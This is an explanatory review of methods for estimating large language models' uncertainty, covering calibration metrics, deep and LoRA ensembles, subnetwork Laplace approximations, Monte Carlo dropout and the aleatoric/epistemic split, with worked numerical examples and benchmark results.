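# Estimating the uncertainty of large language models by varying some of their parameters or attention heads

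## What is being estimated, and why full ensembles are expensive

Estimating the uncertainty of a large language model (LLM) means giving each answer a number that indicates how likely it is to be wrong. Users can then check the doubtful answers by hand and accept the rest. An established method is to train several neural networks on the same data and compare their predictions. If the networks disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Few users can afford to train and run several LLMs, so researchers have tried changing only a small part of one model several times and measuring how much its predictions vary. Many of their tests used open models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and some used much smaller text or image classifiers.

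### Why a high probability is not enough

An LLM writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by giving token k, with score z_k, the probability exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability that the unchanged model assigns to its own answer is therefore a measure of confidence that requires no extra computation. Tests of uncertainty methods use it as a baseline called maximum softmax probability (MSP).

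But this is the probability that certain words come next, and likely words can still be false. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in school mathematics. After a mistake in the working, the wrong result can have a probability close to 1 because it follows from the lines above it. On GSMHard, a difficult set of arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.1-8B (an open model with 8 billion parameters) got 35% of the answers right, and the probability of its final-answer tokens differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. If that gap was all overconfidence, the average probability was about 0.97. Averaging over the whole response, including the working, reduced the gap because wrong solutions tend to contain more improbable steps, but it was still 46 points with an arithmetic mean and 32 with a geometric mean.

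A separate problem is that the model's probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*). Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give an example where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put about 0.50 of its probability on first tokens of acceptable names, but the most likely of these, "Saint", had only 0.244, while the unacceptable token "Mos" had 0.312.

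Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was right. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, the two matched well when the model answered directly. Both instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning broke this match. Yeom and colleagues studied cases where a model gave the right answer substantial probability but still began with a wrong token. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion, while in base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Such cases made up about 3% to 10% of the tuned models' errors, so they explain at most part of the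 problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also supports this view, reporting no clear separation between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was near 0 when a user had supplied them and up to 60% when the assistant had.

### Three ways to track error

A better estimate should track error more closely than this, but "tracking error" can mean three things, and a method can succeed at one while failing at another.

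Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

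ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The 62-point gap above is an ECE of 0.622. That figure depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins, because it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the right answer. A p of 0.9 contributes 0.11 and a p of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. Only the true probabilities minimise expected NLL, so it favours predictions that are sharp as well as calibrated.

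Ranking quality depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also evaluates ranking, by measuring how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the most uncertain ones. Rejecting answers at random scores 0, and rejecting every wrong answer first scores 1.

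A small example separates calibration from ranking. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 700 right.

- If it states a confidence of 0.7 every time, its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, and a user with time to check 100 answers has no idea which to pick.
- If it states 0.9 on 500 questions and gets 450 of them right, and 0.5 on the other 500 and gets 250 right, its ECE is again zero. The AUROC is now 0.74, and the NLL falls from 0.61 to 0.51.
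- If it states 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one, the AUROC is a perfect 1, while the ECE with ten equal bins is 0.29.

In practice, a model's confidence can be nearly constant. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the answer-token confidence of Qwen3-8B-Thinking had an ECE of 0.042 on the word problems of GSM8K, where the model's accuracy was 95.8%, and 0.190 on GSMHard, where its accuracy was 81.0%. Both ECEs equal the error rate, as they would if the model gave every answer a confidence of 1. The ECE on GSM8K is low only because the model seldom made mistakes there.

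Calibration is also the easiest of the three to repair. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise NLL on held-out labelled examples. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. The options keep their order, so the model's answer never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, Ma and colleagues fitted a T of 2.37, and the ECE of the answer-token confidence fell from 0.622 to 0.091. A method that needs several models has to be compared with a single temperature-scaled model, because beating the ECE of an uncorrected model is weak evidence if temperature scaling would have lowered it as much.

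However, temperature scaling cannot improve the AUROC on two-option questions, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. With more options, the ranking can change. The fitted temperature also may not work well on other data. When Ma and colleagues applied the correction fitted on GSMHard to the easier GSM8K, Llama's ECE on GSM8K rose by 0.213.

The remaining meaning concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. The test is whether these inputs get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones, again measured by AUROC. A good result does not establish that the score ranks errors, because a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call good calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour once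 the data change, and warn that a model can remain confidently wrong on the changed data after temperature scaling.

### The deep ensemble as the reference method

An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions one averages and compares. The version that serves as the yardstick is the deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The recipe is short. Start M networks of the same design from different random parameter values, train each one separately on the whole training set in its own random order, and average the predicted probabilities:

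p(y | x) = (1/M) × Σ p(y | x, θ_m)

Here x is the input, y a possible answer and θ_m the parameters of network m. They recommended M = 5 networks by default. They also tried training each network on a different random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the data, so each network learns from fewer distinct examples.

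Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, outperforming less compute-intensive approximations on calibration and on unfamiliar inputs. The usual explanation is that networks with different starting points settle into quite different solutions, which all fit the training data but make different predictions where those data provide little evidence. Methods that stay close to one solution miss this variety and underestimate uncertainty. However, the advantage of deep ensembles narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

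In Bayesian terms, the M trained networks can also be seen as a rough sample from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values given the training data. Ideally, one would average predictions over the whole posterior, but this is impossible for a large network. Methods that need less compute replace each trained network with a perturbed copy, which is a version of a model made by randomly changing some of its parameters or heads.

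### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Averaging several predictions gives a new confidence figure, but it doesn't show how much the predictions disagree. The standard way to measure that disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction.
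- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the copies' own entropies. It stands for the uncertainty that would stay however much data the model saw.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. It stands for limited knowledge of the right parameters, which more data could reduce.

That difference is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains it as how much learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the aleatoric part with the request to name a city in the UK. Many answers are correct, so a model with perfectly known parameters would still spread its probability over them.

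Suppose three copies answer a question with two options. In one case, two copies favour option A and one favours B. In the other, all three make the same prediction with low confidence.

| | Copies disagree | Copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.633, 0.367) |
| Copy 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.633, 0.367) |
| Copy 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.633, 0.367) |
| Averaged prediction | (0.633, 0.367) | (0.633, 0.367) |
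| Total uncertainty | 0.657 nats | 0.657 nats |
| Aleatoric part | 0.325 nats | 0.657 nats |
| Mutual information | 0.332 nats | 0 |

The averaged prediction is the same in both cases. Disagreement, as measured by mutual information, accounts for half of the uncertainty in the left-hand case and none in the right-hand case.

Mutual information can only flag errors on which the copies differ. If all three copies give 0.99 to the same wrong answer, it is zero. This matters a good deal for perturbed copies, which share nearly all their parameters and so are likely to share many of their errors. Mutual information also depends on how large a random change the researcher makes, so 0.3 nats from one method does not mean the same as 0.3 nats from another.

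The split itself is open to objection. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) found incoherencies in both measures and questioned whether the two parts should add up to the total. They supported their argument with computer vision experiments. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another. It seems safest to treat mutual information as a measure of disagreement, and to test whether that disagreement is related to error.

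In one such test, which needed no extra training, Ma and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B several times with dropout, which disables random units of the network, and turned the mutual information at the answer tokens into a confidence. On GSMHard, this method's ECE was 0.152, against 0.622 for the plain answer-token probability. On GSM8K, its ECE was 0.149, worse than the 0.053 achieved by averaging token probabilities over the whole response. They also picked the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

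### The M-fold bill

A deep ensemble of M models takes M times the training, storage and memory of a single model, and M forward passes for every prediction. This is inconvenient for a small image classifier and usually impractical for an LLM. According to Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, one copy of LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion parameters, takes 25 GB on disk, so five copies take 125 GB. For this reason, earlier ensembles of fully fine-tuned LLMs were limited to GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

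Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, avoids training each member from scratch. But all members then start from the same pretrained parameters, not from the random starting points that made them differ. Wang and colleagues note that this may reduce the benefit of the ensemble. Restoring the random starting points would require pretraining M times, and pretraining is by far the largest expense.

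### The parts that cheaper methods vary

Methods that need fewer computing resources than a full ensemble keep most of the model fixed, so understanding them requires some knowledge of the model's parts. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Each position in the text has a vector of d numbers, and the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer both add to that vector.

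The attention part moves information between positions, and it does so through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position by multiplying the vectors there by three weight matrices. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the notation of Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, the output of a head is

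Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d_k is d divided by the number of heads. A layer with d = 4,096 and 32 heads gives each head 128 numbers to work with. The layer then sets the outputs of all heads side by side and multiplies them by one more matrix, the output projection. This is the same as giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results, so setting one head's output to zero removes one term from a sum and leaves the layer's other heads as they were.

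The feed-forward part processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It usually has more parameters than the attention part. In the image model ViT-B/16, Gabetni and colleagues count 4.7 million per layer in the feed-forward part and 2.3 million in the attention part.

Instead of switching heads off, one can vary a small addition to the weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common kind (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) as a cheap way to fine-tune. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix W0 and learns an update made of two thin matrices:

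W = W0 + BA

If W0 is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is the number of components in the update, each a column of B times a row of A. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one.

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, W0 has 16,777,216 parameters. An adapter of rank 8, the rank used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many. Wang and colleagues attached rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices of LLaMA-13b, which gave each ensemble member about 6 million trainable parameters and a 30 MB file. Five such members and the shared base model fit in a little over 25 GB, whereas five full copies would need 125 GB. Each member still needs its own forward pass for every prediction, and it remains to be shown that copies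 that differ in so few parameters will disagree on the inputs where their predictions are likely to be wrong.

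## Theory: what is lost when only some parameters are treated as uncertain

Perturbed copies of a model can disagree only through the parameters that differ between them. Calculating how much disagreement is lost when the other parameters stay fixed requires a simple posterior, such as the Laplace approximation. This is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the trained parameters and narrow in directions where the training data constrain them tightly.

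### The Laplace approximation step by step

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, recommend the method as a cheap addition to an already trained network. It has three steps.

1. Train the network as usual. Training minimises a loss L(θ), the sum of the NLL over the training examples and a penalty on large weights. The penalty corresponds to a prior, a distribution over parameter values before any data, which here is a Gaussian around zero. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−L(θ)), and the trained parameters θ̂ sit at its peak.
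2. Measure the curvature of the loss at θ̂. The slope there is zero, so nearby the loss is roughly L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Putting this into exp(−L) gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. H is therefore the precision (inverse covariance), and steep curvature means low variance.
3. Translate this into uncertainty about a prediction. Let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the parameters for a given input. A small parameter change δ moves the output by about gᵀδ, so the variance of the output is gᵀH⁻¹g.

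In practice, researchers replace the exact H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. For a regression model with noise variance 1 and prior precision λ, this matrix is the sum of g_n g_nᵀ over the training examples, plus λ times the identity matrix. Running the real network with weights drawn from the resulting Gaussian can work poorly, so researchers commonly predict with the linear approximation from step 3 instead. Perturbed copies of an LLM do run the real network, so the formula describes them well only when the random changes are small.

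For a question with two options, let f be the log-odds of the first option and v the variance of f. The averaged probability of the first option is approximately σ(f / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ is the logistic function. The square root acts like a temperature that varies by input. With f = 2, the probability is 0.88 if v is 0 and 0.71 if v is 10. The answer stays the same, but the ranking of questions by confidence can change. A single fitted temperature cannot change that ranking when there are two options.

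H is hard to store because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For the image classifier ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, H would take about 500 TB. It would take 17 GB for a rank-8 adapter with 65,536 parameters, and about 144 TB for one of Wang and colleagues' ensemble members, which has 6 million adapter parameters. So even Laplace-LoRA, which applies the approximation only to adapter weights, has to simplify H further.

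### Why fixing parameters can only lower the variance

Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained on one example with gradient (1, 1), noise variance 1 and a prior precision of 1. Then H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and its inverse is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]. An input with g = (1, 1) therefore has a variance of 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 2/3 = 2/3. If the second parameter stays at its trained value, only the top-left entry of H matters, and the variance falls by a quarter, to 1/2.

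The missing uncertainty comes from a trade-off between the parameters. The training example constrains only their sum, so one can rise while the other falls without worsening the fit. Once the second parameter is fixed, the same example constrains the first directly.

The general argument rests on another way of writing the variance:

gᵀH⁻¹g = the maximum over v of (gᵀv)² / (vᵀHv)

Here v is a direction in which the parameters move. The numerator is the squared change in the output, and the denominator is the curvature of the loss along v. The variance is large if some direction changes the prediction a lot while hardly raising the loss. Fixing parameters removes directions from the search, so the maximum can only fall or stay the same. In the example, the best direction is (1, 1), with a ratio of 4/6. Fixing the second parameter leaves only (1, 0), with a ratio of 1/2. The same argument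 applies to low-dimensional subspaces, which also restrict v, and to adapters, which keep the original weights fixed.

Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) prove in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that treating only a subset of parameters as uncertain either underestimates or matches the full model's variance, averaged over inputs. They also prove that adding parameters to the subset never increases the underestimate.

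The shortfall in variance depends on the input, so it can change how errors are ranked, and scaling up every variance by the same factor won't fully correct it. The table shows three inputs to the two-parameter model. Its last column ignores the off-diagonal entries of H, which is another common way to save memory.

| Gradient g | Both parameters | First parameter only | First only, weaker prior | Both, diagonal of H only |
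|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The training example provides no evidence about the second input, so its variance stays at its prior value of 2. With both parameters uncertain, this variance is three times that of the first input. With only one parameter uncertain, the two inputs have equal variance. If the second input's gradient shrinks slightly to (0.9, −0.9), its full variance is 1.62, still above the first input's, but its restricted variance is 0.405, which is below the first input's. A subset can therefore lose most of the variance on the unfamiliar inputs that a user would want to detect. How often this happens in a real network depends on its H and on which parameters remain uncertain.

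The bound assumes the same prior before and after the restriction. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2020) deliberately drops this assumption. It multiplies the prior precision by the share of parameters in the subset, to keep the predictive variance at about its original size. In the example, the prior precision falls from 1 to 1/2 and the variance for (1, 1) returns to exactly 2/3, but the variance for the second input is still only a third of what it should be. The bound also doesn't apply to methods that set the size of the random changes by hand. These can produce any amount of disagreement, though not necessarily on the right inputs.

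### Choosing the parameters

The simplest choice is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The output is a linear function of these weights, so the linear approximation is exact. However, this choice treats everything the earlier layers compute as certain. In a small regression problem with two separate clusters of inputs, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues found that last-layer inference kept less of the uncertainty between the clusters than inference over a well-chosen subset of weights from the whole network.

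They chose their subset by minimising the Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the full posterior and the restricted one. Finding the best subset exactly is infeasible because each weight's contribution depends on all the others. Treating the weights as independent for this step makes the squared distance equal to the sum of the omitted weights' variances, so the best subset is the weights with the largest variances. They then used the full covariance matrix within that subset.

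A weight can have a large variance because it has no effect. When the variances for ResNet-18 were estimated from the diagonal of H, the rule selected weights attached to dead units, which output zero on every training image. The data do not constrain such weights, so their variance equals that of the prior. The ResNet-18 experiments therefore switched to SWAG, which estimates variances from how much the weights move late in training and ignores weights with zero gradients.

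With this change, they kept 42,438 weights uncertain, or 0.38% of the network. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on clean and artificially corrupted images.

| Method | NLL, clean | NLL, worst corruption | ECE, clean | ECE, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Random subset | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
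| Largest variances | 0.27 | 1.47 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.21 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The choice of weights clearly mattered, since a random subset of the same size barely improved on the single network. But the comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers tuned its prior precision on validation data, while the single network had no temperature scaling, which might have produced some of the same gain. On unrotated handwritten digits, the method raised the ECE from the single network's value of almost zero to 0.05.

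The ranking results are also more modest. At separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.91, the single network had 0.86, and the subset did about as well as the single network. The subset helped more at separating digits from pictures of clothing, where its AUROC was close to the ensemble's 0.90 and the single network's was 0.72.

Raha and colleagues start from the predictive variance instead of the distance between posteriors. Since gᵀH⁻¹g depends on the gradient as well as on H, a parameter with a near-zero gradient adds little however uncertain it is. Their first rule, Gradient-Laplace, keeps the k parameters with the largest average squared gradients over a reference dataset. With equal priors, this is the opposite of picking the largest variances from the diagonal of H, because large squared gradients make the diagonal entries large and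 the variances small. Their second rule, Greedy-Laplace, shortlists 2k parameters by the same criterion, then repeatedly takes the one with the largest diagonal entry and updates the matrix to account for its overlap with those that remain.

They prove two optimality results for Gradient-Laplace. The first assumes that swapping parameters leaves the average matrix of gradient products unchanged, except on its diagonal. Under this assumption, as the training set grows, the probability that Gradient-Laplace gives the best subset of size k tends to 1, and so does the probability that the largest-variance rule gives the worst. The second assumes that the off-diagonal entries are small and that the largest and smallest diagonal entries differ enough. Gradient-Laplace then does at least as well as the largest-variance rule.

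Three things limit what follows for uncertainty estimation:

- "Best" means closest to the full Laplace variance averaged over inputs like the training data. A weight that only matters on unfamiliar inputs has a small average gradient, so Gradient-Laplace would leave it out.
- The "worst" result concerns variances taken from the diagonal of H, the version that Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues gave up for ResNet-18.
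- The theory assumes that k³ log p / N tends to zero, where p is the number of parameters and N the number of training examples. In the regression experiment below, this quantity is already about 3 for the smallest subset.

The new rules nevertheless did better in experiments. For a network of 98,801 parameters that predicts a song's release year, both rules came much closer to the full Laplace standard deviation than the largest-variance rule did. The same was true of an image classifier with 1.7 million parameters, where Greedy-Laplace did best. These tests measure closeness to the full approximation, which can itself be wrong. The researchers also checked how often 95% intervals contained the right value, but they took that value from a stronger reference network, so the check would miss errors that both networks share.

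A more practical test used a game in which a model with 11,001 parameters chooses among five options and must explore to find a rare large reward. Regret is the total reward lost by choosing badly over 16,000 rounds, averaged over 25 runs. With 500 uncertain parameters, regret was 8,212 for Gradient-Laplace, 33,796 for the largest-variance rule and 30,266 for the last layer. With 100 uncertain parameters, Gradient-Laplace's regret was 38,177, no better than the last layer's, while Greedy-Laplace's was 21,569. The standard errors with 100 were around 6,000 to 7,000, so only the result with 500 is clear.

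None of these experiments involved a language model, and scaling them up would be hard. The linearised method needs one backward pass per output, and an LLM has an output for every token in its vocabulary. A subset of 42,438 weights would be only 0.0005% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The theory therefore explains what can go wrong when most of an LLM's weights stay fixed, but not which weights to vary.

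### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Dropout is another way to get a posterior, and it doesn't require H. During training, it sets random units to zero for each example, which reduces overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training this way can amount to fitting a distribution over weights.

Dropout can be described with weight matrices of the form W = M × diag(z), where M is not random and each entry of z is randomly 0 or 1. A zero removes a column of M, which has the same effect as dropping a unit. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) of this distribution from the posterior makes the two more alike. The objective has two terms. The first is the expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training data under random weights, and estimating it with one random draw per example gives the ordinary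 dropout loss. The second keeps the distribution close to the prior and is approximately the usual penalty on large weights. Training with dropout before every weight layer therefore fits M as part of an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions.

To estimate uncertainty with dropout, one leaves it on at test time, averages the predictions of several runs, and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. On about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, Gal and Ghahramani found that an ordinary dropout network extrapolated to an absurd value with full confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still absurd, but the spread showed that it was uncertain.

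The argument depends on training with dropout. If an LLM was trained without it, M was never fitted to work with random zeros, so switching off units or heads afterwards samples from a distribution that was never fitted to the data. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* that the Bayesian reading does not transfer directly to such models.

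Even with dropout training, the approximation can be poor. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier work that reached this conclusion and describes the method's effectiveness as debated. One reason is that, at a fixed dropout rate, disagreement between the copies need not reflect how much the model has learned. Suppose a model has a single weight M, the true relation is y = 2x, and dropout zeroes the input 10% of the time. Without a weight penalty, training gives M = 2, so the copies predict 2x nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Their variance is 0.36x² however many examples the model has seen. The Laplace variance would shrink towards zero as examples accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should.

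### Disagreement without the epistemic label

Mutual information has a related problem even when the posterior is exact. Wimmer and colleagues consider a yes/no question where every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which represents complete ignorance. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum, but mutual information is only 0.19 of the total 0.69 nats, and average entropy makes up the other 0.50. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds, even though this reflects more knowledge because every value in between has been ruled out.

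Mutual information also depends on where on the probability scale the disagreement occurs. Two copies that give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats. If they give 0.75 and 0.95, the gap is the same, but the mutual information is 0.042 nats.

The aleatoric part is the entropy averaged over the model's current beliefs, so it changes when those beliefs change, even though the randomness in the world does not. The aleatoric and epistemic parts also cannot simply add up to the total. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin toss.

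Wimmer and colleagues found similar problems in experiments with ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations. On CIFAR-10, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, though it should have risen toward its true value. When they reduced images of handwritten digits to 3 × 3 pixels, the ensemble's accuracy collapsed, but its mutual information stayed very low. On shapes absent from the training data, almost only the epistemic part rose with the Laplace method, while both parts rose with the ensemble, so the split depended on the method as well as the data. Entropy-based measures are still popular, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls them arguably the most common approach while acknowledging the challenge to them.

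One reply is to stop calling mutual information epistemic uncertainty and use it only as an error score. Wimmer and colleagues describe it as closer to a measure of "divergence or conflict" than of ignorance. Kim and colleagues take this approach, masking attention heads at random and using mutual information to measure how much a prediction depends on particular heads, without claiming to sample from a posterior. They expect more errors when this dependence is high, because a well-supported answer should survive the loss of a few heads if other heads carry the same information.

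This avoids the objection to the label but loses the guarantees that came with it. There is no longer a theoretical basis for choosing the size of the random changes or for expecting the score to fall with more training data. Such a score therefore has to be justified by testing whether it ranks errors better than MSP.

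## Calibration tests: probability distributions over adapter weights

LoRA adapters are a natural place to add randomness, because many users train one anyway and an adapter has far fewer parameters than the model. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to turn one adapter into a distribution over adapters. Most of these researchers measured calibration on multiple-choice questions.

### The multiple-choice test

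Researchers fine-tune a model on a small set of questions, then measure its accuracy, ECE and NLL on held-out questions from the same set and on questions from other sets. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used six sets of commonsense and school-science questions.

| Dataset | Content | Training questions | Test questions | Answer labels |
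|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG-S (WinoGrande, small) | Fill a gap in a sentence | 640 | 1,267 | 2 |
| WG-M (WinoGrande, medium) | The same, with more training data | 2,258 | 1,267 | 2 |
| ARC-C | Harder school science | 1,119 | 299 | 5 |
| ARC-E | Easier school science | 2,251 | 570 | 5 |
| OBQA | Elementary science facts | 4,957 | 500 | 4 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 3,270 | 2 |

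Each answer is a single token, such as a letter. Wang and colleagues take the model's probabilities for the permitted tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. If a model gives the letters a to d probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.5 to unrelated tokens, the rescaled probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. This avoids the problem of one answer having several wordings, but it works only for questions that come with a list of options.

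For the shifted tests, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on OBQA and tested on other datasets. They treat ARC as a small shift and the college chemistry and physics questions from MMLU as a large one. MMLU is a large collection of exam questions.

They report averages and standard deviations over three training runs. These standard deviations don't include the variation that comes from the choice of test questions. With 299 questions and an accuracy of 82%, that variation alone gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so many of the accuracy differences below are too small to interpret.

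### Why fine-tuning on little data causes overconfidence

Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA-13b was well calibrated but often wrong on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice set, when they put three solved examples in the prompt and did not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning made it more accurate but much too confident in its remaining mistakes.

The training loss explains much of this. On a question with two options, let f be the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. The loss is log(1 + exp(−f)). Even after the model answers every training question correctly, training can still lower the loss by increasing f. Raising f from 2 to 4 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018.

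The gaps between logits then tend to grow on new questions too, including those the model gets wrong. Suppose the model gets 78% of new questions right, with the same gap on each. As the gap grows from 2 to 4, NLL on these questions rises from 0.57 to 0.90, even though the model's answers don't change.

After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on WG-S with an ordinary adapter, it answered 77.9% of the test questions correctly. But its NLL was 0.88, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both options a probability of 0.5 on every question.

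Small datasets make the problem worse because an adapter can fit them easily. Wang and colleagues trained their 6-million-parameter adapters on as few as 397 questions. When Shi and colleagues trained on all six of their sets together (20,652 questions), the ordinary adapter's ECE was 0.047, against 0.170 on WG-S alone. They also went through the combined data twice instead of five times, so shorter training may account for part of the difference.

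### LoRA ensembles

The most direct remedy is to train several adapters on one frozen model and average their predictions. Wang and colleagues usually trained five. All five begin with identical predictions because the matrix B starts at zero. Their predictions diverge during training because each adapter has different random starting values in the matrix A and is trained on the questions in a different order. Either difference alone was enough to make the ensemble useful, but question order contributed more.

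The ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than its average member. Adding more adapters, up to 20, helped further, but with diminishing returns. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single adapter several times with dropout left on, improved results only marginally with the same number of predictions.

However, the ensembles could remain badly overconfident:

| Dataset (five adapters, LLaMA-13b) | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
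|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| OBQA | 85% | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ARC-C | 69% | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU social sciences | 60% | 0.28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 41% | 0.40 | 4.04 |

On the last three sets, the ensemble's NLL was worse than the 1.39 that equal probabilities for four options would give. Its accuracy on the last set was 41%, and if the ECE there was all overconfidence, the averaged prediction had a mean confidence of about 0.81. An average can be that confident only if the adapters mostly agree. The five adapters, which had the same base model and 411 training questions, evidently made many of the same mistakes.

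Very strong weight decay on B, which shrinks the matrix at every training step, did stop the rise in NLL. The strongest setting removed 5% of B per step, compared with 0.00005% at the usual setting. Strong weight decay tended to improve calibration but reduce accuracy. Combining it with an ensemble gave the best NLL.

Stopping training early and penalising predictions that differ from the pretrained model's also restrained the adapters. When applied strongly, either method could remove the benefit of ensembling, because it keeps all the members close to the same starting model. Making each adapter less overconfident can therefore conflict with making the adapters differ.

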